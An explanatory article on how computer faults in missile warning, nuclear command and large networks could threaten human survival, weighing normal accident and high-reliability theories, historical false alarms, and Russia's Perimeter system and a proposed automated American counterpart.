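# Computer failure as a threat to human survival: false nuclear alarms, automatic launch and network collapse

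## How missile warning, launch decisions and computer networks work

Nuclear-armed states use computers to detect missile attacks and to send orders to their nuclear forces. Power companies also use computers to balance supply with demand, banks to settle payments, and supermarkets to reorder food. When one of these systems fails, it usually interrupts a service and costs some money before it is repaired. Engineers, historians of nuclear weapons and researchers on global risk disagree about whether a computer fault could do much more harm than that, and whether it could even end civilisation.

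Most of the argument concerns two chains of events. In the first, a warning computer reports an attack that is not happening, and a national leader launches missiles in response. In the second, a network collapse cuts so many people off from power, money and food for so long that their societies never recover.

### From the launch of a missile to the president

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. While the engines burn, infrared sensors on American satellites can detect the heat of the exhaust. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the Kings Weapons* (2025), the satellites immediately transmit the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent.

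Ground radar detects a missile launched from inside Russia later than satellites do, because the missile must first rise above the horizon, as Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. It can, however, detect missiles launched from submarines close to American shores. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30.

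The warning centres must then interpret what the sensors pick up. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. The manual divides the work into detection (picking out a launch against background noise such as solar glare or the aurora), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens anyone of concern to the United States) and notification (telling the command centres). Catching more real launches means accepting more false reports. Staff can adjust the balance, but according to the manual "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". American commanders accept extra false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but they want almost no room for error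 in a warning of an attack on North America. Much of this work is automatic, but Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that human operators still interpret the data.

A suspicious report moves up through several levels of conference call, and the president joins at the highest. During the Cold War the Pentagon's command centre would open a Missile Display Conference with NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's duty director told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as routine for foreign missile launches. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 officers moved up to a threat assessment conference, in which, by Forden's account, senior officers checked the alarming displays against the raw sensor data. The 2011 manual has a National Event conference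 and a National Threat conference.

The US president then decides alone whether to launch. He or she may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to a second primer from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a case with war plans. To order a strike, the president picks a plan and proves his or her identity with a personal code.

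### The minutes available

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed the American timetable for an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust and alert the warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report how confident they are that the threat is real: not at all, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
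| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses a response, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and fire them |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

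By this estimate, the president has about seven minutes to think. Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put the time at less than ten minutes, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser who took the call in 1979, assumed three to seven. The real procedures are secret, so Blair's minute-by-minute timeline is one specialist's reconstruction. The outer limit is more certain because it depends on the missile's flight time, which is around 30 minutes from Russian territory.

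A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time. In Blair's timeline, the silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, so a missile with a fifteen-minute flight would land before they launched unless everyone involved worked much faster. Blair also thinks the early-warning system would probably fail to detect stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast before they hit their targets.

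### Launch on warning and two-sensor confirmation

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. According to another National Security Archive collection, early radars made this possible for the United States, and the satellites of the early 1970s made it more practical. The option is attractive because silos are fixed targets, and a leader who waits may lose both the missiles in them and the means of ordering a reply. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a leader who acted on a false alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake.

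Analysts disagree about how much a country would lose by waiting. War on the Rocks, a magazine of defence analysis, cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. Missile submarines at sea might survive too. Defenders of the option to launch before an attack lands answer that having it does not force a president to use it, and that an attacker who cannot count on destroying missiles in their silos has less reason to attack.

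The terms cause some confusion. American writers often say "launch under attack" for a launch before most of the warheads have landed. A similar Russian term refers to a launch after the first nuclear explosions, while the rest of the attack is still on its way. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) defines a launch-on-warning strike as an attempt to launch missiles before the enemy destroys them, which could cover either case.

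The main technical safeguard is *two-sensor confirmation*, which specialists call "dual phenomenology". A warning counts as confirmed only when two physically different kinds of sensor agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's requirement for two independent sources "using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared. Whatever causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland registered echoes from the moon as missiles, but the moon has no rocket exhaust for an infrared sensor to detect. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds caused a false alarm from a Soviet satellite. Radar would have shown no warhead there.

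Confirmation takes time, though. In Blair's timetable, the president hears the response options at minute nine or ten and the radars report between minutes ten and fifteen, so deliberation can begin on satellite data alone. The rule applies to the warning centres' assessment and does not legally prevent the president from ordering a launch before the radars report.

Analysts say three states have the option of launching on warning today: the United States, Russia and China. The American case is the clearest because successive administrations have openly kept the option. US war plans also include other options, such as a delayed response.

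Russia's launch policy is less clear. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a Soviet procedure that included a deliberate pause before launch. An alarm went to the General Staff, whose duty officer set up a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible without ordering one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A backup system called Perimeter could pass on the launch order if the leadership had been killed. In its 2020 doctrine Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it widened this to cover a massive launch of aircraft and other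 air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that this wording describes launch on warning, but suspects that it may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain.

His reason is that the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its borders, so by the time radars confirmed a satellite warning, the leadership had little time left. That may also explain why experts contradict one another about Russia and the two-sensor rule. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that Russia relies on the rule. *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture* (2019), on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, says that the Soviet Union was never able to do so and that nothing fundamental has changed since. Russia has both kinds of sensor, but few satellites. In 2025 the same site counted what seemed to be only three in the warning system.

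China is building the capability to launch a counterstrike before the first incoming warhead detonates. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert in time for such a counterstrike. Korda interprets this as a two-sensor arrangement like the American one. Richter and Tom doubt this in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They point to Chinese military research on merging data from many sensors into a single verdict, which can make it hard to tell afterwards whether two kinds of sensor agreed independently or one dominated the result. Their evidence is mostly published technical papers, which show what Chinese engineers are working on but little about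 the rules a duty officer would follow, and they say that high confidence isn't possible.

### How networks carry traffic, and how they fail

A computer network splits a message into small packets and labels each with its destination address. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet from one to the next until it arrives. Each router keeps a table of which neighbour offers a good path to which addresses, and routers exchange updates to keep these tables current. If someone cuts a cable, the routers on either side of the break send updates to other routers, and traffic takes another path if one exists.

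Engineers add *redundancy*, meaning spare parts that can take over when something fails, such as a second cable, power supply or data centre. If each of two independent links fails on one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day only once in ten thousand days. According to Hayes, the American missile warning system sends the same message by two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and discards whichever copy arrives second. At times two ground stations process the satellite data in parallel, with one in charge and the other in reserve.

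The arithmetic holds only if the two links are independent. A *common-mode failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. For example, two electric alarm clocks plugged into the same wall socket will both fail if the power goes off. Suppose a shared fault disables both of the links above on one day in a thousand. Double failures then become about eleven times as frequent, and nearly all of them come from the shared fault, so a third link exposed to the same fault would hardly help. In computer networks the shared element is often software, because the backup machine usually runs the same program as the main one and has the same bug.

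Requiring confirmation from both infrared and radar sensors helps guard against false alarms, since the two have few weaknesses in common. But the same computers process and display data from both, and a fault there can put missiles on the screen that neither sensor has detected. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in that part of the system. Hayes notes that the satellites and ground stations that warn of an attack on North America also serve the regional warning system, so one fault could affect both systems.

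A *cascading failure* spreads from part to part, as each broken part overloads or disables the next. When police close a motorway, drivers turn on to the main roads nearby until those jam, and then on to smaller lanes, which jam even sooner although nothing was wrong with them. Power grids can fail in the same way when one line drops out and its current shifts to neighbouring lines that cannot carry the extra load. Redundancy helps only if the spare parts have enough capacity for the diverted load. Otherwise, the connections that let one part stand in for another spread the failure.

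### Four levels of harm

People who call a computer failure "catastrophic" may mean very different things. The mildest is an *outage*, in which a service stops and later comes back. Outages cost money and sometimes kill people, but society carries on. In a *regional disaster*, many people in one country or one part of the world die or lose their livelihoods, but the rest of the world can still send help. A *global catastrophe* kills or ruins a large share of humanity across the world, leaving little outside help. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

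The two chains of events reach these levels differently. A false alarm that set off a large nuclear exchange would go from a technical fault to a global catastrophe within an hour or so. Whether humanity would recover afterwards is a separate question with its own evidence. A network failure would begin as an outage, and to become anything worse it would have to outlast stocks of fuel, food and cash, continue despite repair efforts, and spread to regions that could otherwise help. Evidence that a long blackout could kill thousands of people in one country supports the case for a regional disaster, but not for extinction. Similarly, good reasons to think that some people would survive a failure are not evidence that most would.

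## Two views of nuclear false alarms

Every known false warning of a missile attack has ended without a launch. This does not reassure some researchers, who think that accidents are inevitable in such systems and that a false alarm will eventually lead to a launch. Others think the alarms ended harmlessly because the safeguards work and the people in charge are careful. Much of the theory on both sides comes from the study of industrial accidents.

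### Accidents that come with the system

In 1979 much of a nuclear reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow traced the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. When all four happened together, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

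Perrow built a general theory on cases like this in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), and later summarised it in an encyclopaedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The theory depends on two properties of systems. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts affect one another in ways its designers cannot list in advance. The parts may share a power supply, for instance, or the operators may have to guess what is happening from indirect readings. A system has *tight coupling* when one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene.

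The kind of accident Perrow describes requires both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails the cause is easy to understand, even if nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone can find a substitute or move the class. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls this a *system accident*, or a normal accident, because it follows from the way the system is built, though he accepts that it may be very rare. Most accidents are simpler failures that somebody could have prevented.

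If Perrow is right, trying harder will not be enough. He wanted society to abandon the systems that could do the most damage, scale them back, or rebuild them to be simpler and slower. He also saw a dilemma in how to run them. Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complex systems need local authority because only the people on the spot are likely to understand a small, odd failure. The dilemma is acute in missile warning, where the president has minutes to decide and the people best placed to notice a faulty display are duty officers several levels below.

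The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His publisher, Princeton University Press, says he used formerly classified archives. In the abstract of a conference paper, also called *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons can never be completely safe. They are so complex that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-mode failures. They are so tightly coupled that when one system fails, others soon fail too. Their members also have their own interests, which hinder learning from accidents.

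That last reason was largely Sagan's addition. Perrow credits him with showing how group interests in the nuclear forces made training ineffective and kept people from learning, or led them to learn the wrong lesson. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on Podvig's website, gives an example. NORAD told Senate investigators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody had recorded these events before June 1980, which, whatever the reason, made it hard to learn from them.

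### How a safeguard can cause an accident

Sagan argued that redundancy can do more harm than good, and later applied the argument to guards at nuclear facilities. An extra guard may share a weakness with the others or be a traitor (common-mode error). Each guard may relax because others are watching (social shirking). Managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks (overcompensation).

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is a mistake to treat guards like spare machine parts that have no effect on one another. He added that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task, which would include the officers who watch for missiles. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's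 three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that extra guards could make a site less secure, but not how often they do.

Sagan also worried about overcompensation in countries that had recently built nuclear weapons. In *More Will Be Worse*, he favours giving these countries technology that makes their weapons safer but no readier to use. But he warns that a broad effort to make the weapons safer could be "highly counterproductive" if it left the countries overconfident.

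The false alarms of June 1980 are a good example of a check that created a new danger. NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Borning (1987) explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that these messages had the same form as a report of an attack, with a zero in place of the number of missiles. When a chip failed, other digits replaced the zero.

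Borning, a computer scientist, found a similar case in the first space shuttle. It had four main computers running the same software and a backup running different software. A fix for an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. This happened just before the first launch and delayed it. A shuttle with a single computer would not have needed to keep several in step.

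### Software that nobody can test in a crisis

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the essays he submitted with his resignation, which explain why he thought nobody could ever trust the system's software.

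Parnas begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. If someone puts slightly more weight on a sound bridge, it bends slightly more, so an engineer who has tested it under a few loads can be fairly confident about the loads in between. Engineers can't assume this about software, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. A large program also has too many possible states to test them all. In his experience, military software became reliable only after people had used it in real conditions and corrected what went wrong. The armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defence would have its first realistic test in a nuclear war, with no time for corrections.

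Parnas was writing about missile defence, and attack warning was only one of the jobs its software would have had to do. The existing warning computers are easier to trust because they regularly deal with real missile launches. Borning accepted that routine use would soon expose some mistakes, such as the failure to allow for the moon in 1960. But a warning system also has to work when both sides' nuclear forces are on high alert, and nobody can test it in those conditions without risking the war it is supposed to help prevent. When Borning was writing, the conference call that includes the president had never taken place.

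Borning also did not think that better programming would solve the problem. A mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it does what its specification requires. If the people who wrote the specification forgot about the moon, a program with a flawless proof would still report an attack at moonrise. Smith (1985), in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, acknowledged slow but steady progress in proving programs correct, but such progress does not answer Borning's objection.

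Borning had a similar complaint about calculations of very small risks. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system for launching about 50 missiles on warning, and had calculated the chance that stray signals would match the launch code. He found that even if a thousand stray signals arrived every minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading" because it left out everything else that might go wrong. For example, Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, so it would have given up two-sensor confirmation.

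Borning did not think that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had brought the world close to war, and wrote that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. He worried about a false alarm during a crisis, when officers would be less ready to blame the computer and other alarming reports might be coming in. Something like this had happened on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure and the fleet was on exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which was then a single massive nuclear attack.

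In a crisis, each side's precautions can look like preparations for an attack, so one false alarm could set off a series of alerts on both sides. During a false alarm in June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines, and Soviet forces may well have noticed. Pentagon officials detected no Soviet response, but would not promise that there would be none next time.

### The case that the safeguards work

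Perrow asked why complex systems fail. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied why some complex organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, do dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. Their work led to *high-reliability theory*, which does not assume that people are perfectly rational. Sagan rejects the theory but fairly summarises its central claim that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

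*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these organisations seem to have in common. Their leaders make safety a priority and say so consistently. They have several independent channels for communicating and making decisions, and they let the people closest to a problem act on it. They train constantly, imagine how things might go wrong, and study their near misses. The list comes from a small number of studies of organisations that had already done well. To show that these habits prevent accidents, researchers would also need to know how many organisations had the same habits and failed anyway.

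The American warning system has several of these features. In 1979 and 1980 the command posts held 1,500 to 2,000 Missile Display Conferences a year, according to the reconstruction on Podvig's website. Officers judged that there might be a threat to North America in fewer than a hundred of these a year, and none led to the conference that includes the president. The staff therefore had a great deal of practice in examining suspicious signals and deciding that they were harmless. They could also compare sensors that work on different principles. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), a second-hand summary of Perrow's book, reports that even Perrow used missile warning to illustrate how independent sources can give operators plenty of information.

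NORAD also learned something from the false alarms of June 1980. It changed the format of the test message and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, so a fault in the old program could not disable both computers.

In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 episodes since 1945 in which people have said the world came close to nuclear war, 25 of them crises and 12 technical incidents. He denies that luck explains why nuclear war was avoided. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, prudent, and that the technical incidents were at worst "not-so-close".

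The 1979 false alarm illustrates this view. Warning staff contacted the radar sites and learned that the radars had detected no attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that there was some scepticism from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Wright himself thinks the danger is serious, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated this scepticism. Officers also have good reason to suspect the computer first, because a government that launched a large surprise nuclear attack would be inviting its own destruction.

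Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a longer view of history. Since 1945 eight more states have built the bomb, and nuclear-armed states have been through many crises and some wars, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon again. Gavin thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, notes that scholars have argued for decades over whether mobilisation plans dragged Europe into the First World War, which Borning had used as a precedent for alerts that reinforce each other. CNAS puts more weight on leaders' ability to hold back under pressure.

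The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* also credits past nuclear command systems with a "high level of reliability and safety". It attributes this to their simplicity, and doubts that it will last if the Pentagon keeps adding complexity. To preserve it, designers would have to keep out artificial intelligence and use as little software as possible.

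### Objections and replies

Wright's main objection to the reassuring record is that the worst alarm, in 1979, came before relations with the Soviet Union worsened sharply. Within months, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Officers might have taken the same display far more seriously in a tense week, with a communications failure or an unrelated missile launch on the radar. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* goes further, arguing that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

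Tertrais would answer that his survey includes 25 crises, and that leaders were careful in those too. High-reliability theorists can add that they recommend giving people near the problem the authority to act, so a sceptical duty officer is a safeguard rather than a stroke of luck. This argument is good when it was the officer's job to judge the warning, but much weaker when the officer had to break the rules, because the organisation cannot count on the next officer to do the same. Few of the crises included a serious false alarm, so they are better evidence of leaders' caution than of how leaders would interpret a false warning under pressure.

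Normal accident theory is weak in a different way, because it is very hard to refute. An accidental nuclear war would confirm it, but its supporters also count near misses in its favour, even those in which the safeguards worked. The theory implies that an accident is inevitable but gives no indication of whether to expect one in ten years or ten thousand. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that normal accident theory is too pessimistic about what engineers can achieve and that high-reliability theory oversimplifies the problem.

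Perrow had an explanation for the long period without a catastrophe. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He did not regard it as a system accident, since people had made large and avoidable mistakes, but he wondered why it had happened only once. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. In each case something else was missing, such as a crowd nearby or the wrong wind. A catastrophe needs many conditions at once, so even a dangerous system can go for decades without one. But if both theories predict a long quiet period, its occurrence is not a reason to prefer either one, and the details of the individual alarms are better evidence.

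Parnas's critics dispute his picture of software. Halpern, in The New Atlantis, calls software the most "well-behaved tool ever developed", because it never wears out, is cheap to repair and always gives the same output for the same input. That consistency is useful once someone has tried the input, but Borning worried about combinations of inputs that come up only in a crisis, and a program that handles those wrongly will do so every time. Repairs also carry risk. Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of fixes to a program introduce a new error.

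The warning computers are tightly coupled to the missiles only if leaders plan to launch before the incoming warheads land. Perrow noted that air traffic control became safer once it had separation rules and narrow routes, because a mistake in one place was less likely to affect another. Borning mentions a proposal by Blair to loosen the coupling in nuclear forces in a similar way, by delaying any retaliation for 24 hours after an attack. Wright would remove launch on warning from American war plans. People who trust the safeguards could support either idea too, because the officers who caught the past false alarms needed time to do so. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, argues for regular fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems, which is closer to the high-reliability approach of looking for faults and fixing them.

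### The facts in dispute

Pessimists and optimists disagree on one point about how far the alarms went. Both accept that in June 1980 about a hundred B-52 crews received orders to start their engines and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Pessimists emphasize the steps the military took, while optimists emphasize those that remained before a launch, including a decision by the president, who never joined a warning conference. Neither side has a full list of cases. Bennett points out that secrecy makes the known close calls a biased and incomplete sample, and that the real number is presumably higher. In 1987 Borning wrote that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way, although the Soviet satellite alarm had happened more than three years earlier.

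They also disagree about how likely people are to misread the next alarm. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed implausible, and it is hard to know how much people would doubt a similar alarm in a crisis. The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a better test because relations were bad. Chatham House has compared it with the Russian scare over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, partly to see how the security environment affects such decisions. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in 1983, apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This partly supports the optimists, but a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles would have given him less reason to doubt it.

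The hardest question is what human judgment contributes. Borning thought that it was essential in 1979 and 1980, and that the procedures left enough time for people to notice a computer failure. The reconstruction of the 1980 alarms is more critical of the officers, who gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. On 3 June, by the Senate investigators' account, every command post was convinced that the data were false, yet the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. The investigators thought he did it to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The reconstruction calls that explanation "way too generous" and argues that people were following a checklist that had no instructions for a situation in which nobody trusted the computer.

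## The case for automatic retaliation, and the case against

If the first missiles of a war killed a country's leaders or cut off their orders, its surviving missiles might never be launched. Specialists call such an attack *decapitation*. The Soviet Union feared it enough to build a system that could order a counterstrike after its leaders were dead, and two American writers have proposed a faster one for the United States. In a fully automatic version, computers would give the order with little or no human decision at the time. An enemy who could not prevent retaliation would have much less reason to strike first, but the computers might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

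### Retaliation without leaders

Soviet commanders had long expected an American first strike. Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor had believed that the United States was preparing one (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). In a 1972 exercise, the Kremlin's leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise.

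A government with this fear has several options, and most of them make a mistaken war more likely. It can attack first when it thinks the enemy is about to, as Soviet military leaders wanted to be able to do in the 1960s. It can also launch on warning, or let officers fire if they lose touch with the capital. *Out of the Loop*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation creates a risk that a rogue officer will start a war. An automatic system need not fire until bombs have exploded.

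The American strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a *doomsday machine*, a buried device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions, the computer would set off the device and nobody could intervene. The machine has merits as a deterrent, because the threat is terrifying and an enemy can't hope that the president will lose his nerve. But Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it once it was on, and a single failure would kill everyone.

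In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has such a machine, with about 50 hydrogen bombs cased in cobalt to spread deadly fallout. Even an accidental American bomb could set it off, Slate notes. Slate credits the physicist Leo Szilard with first working out how such a machine could be built. The real Soviet system had no cobalt bombs and would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles.

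### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union began work on its system, Perimeter, in the 1970s and put it into service in January 1985. Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) and Khodorkovsky's *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026) describe broadly the same sequence.

1. The early-warning system reports an attack, and the leadership sends the preliminary command that makes a launch possible.
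2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
3. Officers in a protected command post check whether they can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. As long as they can, they wait for orders.
4. If bombs have exploded and the lines are dead, the officers acquire the authority to launch, and they decide whether to use it.
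5. On their order, command rockets take off. These carry radio equipment instead of warheads and broadcast a coded launch order as they fly over the country.
6. The missiles in surviving silos receive the order and launch without any action by their own crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the command rockets, one of several backup channels, but people often use the nickname "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement.

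Perimeter may have made false alarms less dangerous. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is real. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, told Wired magazine that this was the purpose. Another Wired source, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

This would also explain the secrecy, since a secret system can reassure its owners even though it can't deter an enemy. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still called the system "alleged" and treated Wired's article as its public unveiling. However, Yarynich was speaking long after the event, and people who have worked on a weapon have some reason to describe it favorably.

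### Whether it was ever fully automatic

The last stage was certainly automatic, since the silo missiles needed no crew once the rockets were broadcasting. The dispute is about step four, the officers' decision in the bunker.

Soviet designers considered a system that would launch without a further human order. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) draws on Podvig's book to describe an early version. Once the leadership had switched it on, the command rockets would take off unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. The planners abandoned this design because they feared they might be unable to stop the process, which is close to Kahn's reason for rejecting his doomsday machine. General Andran Danilevich told the Pentagon's contractor that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but found them "too dangerous and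 unreliable". However, several other officials said in the same interviews that the automatic trigger had gone into service, for use only in a crisis.

The best evidence against those officials is an internal Communist Party document from 1985, which Podvig posted in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). In it Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party department that oversaw the defence industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system had not received enough attention. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy they had. Belyakov was well placed to know what the armed forces had, and he is unlikely to have written this if they already had such a system. The interviews, by contrast, depend on memory, a limitation that the contractor's own analysts acknowledged.

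In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He revised this slightly in a 2026 article, writing that after the preliminary command the system needed only confirmation of an attack. In principle it could have run without further human input even in the 1980s, but Soviet forces did not operate it that way. The officials may have disagreed because some were describing what the equipment could do and others how the armed forces used it.

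### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 three news organisations published an investigation of Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) relies on Russian procurement records, which show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. The records are good evidence that Russia carried out a very large building project, but not that it had ever switched the system off. Podvig replied that it had not. He cited a poster on the history of the unit that runs the bunker, which in his view leaves no doubt that the system had been operating for some time.

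It is less clear whether the upgraded system can launch without the officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop and later upgrade Perimeter, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, an officer still makes the final decision. In automatic mode, the sequence runs by itself once the leadership has selected that mode and the programmed conditions occur. The Insider also cites a Russian colonel who wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023. Khalin's statement deserves some weight because he worked on the system, but it describes a technical capability and does not show that Russian leaders have ever turned the automatic mode on.

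Khodorkovsky, a Russian opposition figure, thinks there is an enormous difference between automatic launch and launch by a person, because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig doubts that an officer in the bunker makes much difference, because if the officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, the light could be wired directly to the key. He worries more about the start of the sequence, where computers already process the warning data and a leader might send the preliminary command almost mechanically.

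An incident from the 1970s gives Khodorkovsky some support. The Soviet rocket forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. According to Podvig, only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Automatic equipment would have obeyed the command. Still, officers in the bunker would find a mistake harder to spot, because they would be hearing nothing from the capital and their sensors would be registering explosions.

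### A proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need automation because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. They quoted a RAND Corporation engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of launch. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An artificial intelligence system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from those the president had approved, and give the order.

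They also discussed three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as land-based missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many deaths before it retaliated. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could put missiles close to its adversaries, so that those countries had equally little warning and might agree to arms control.

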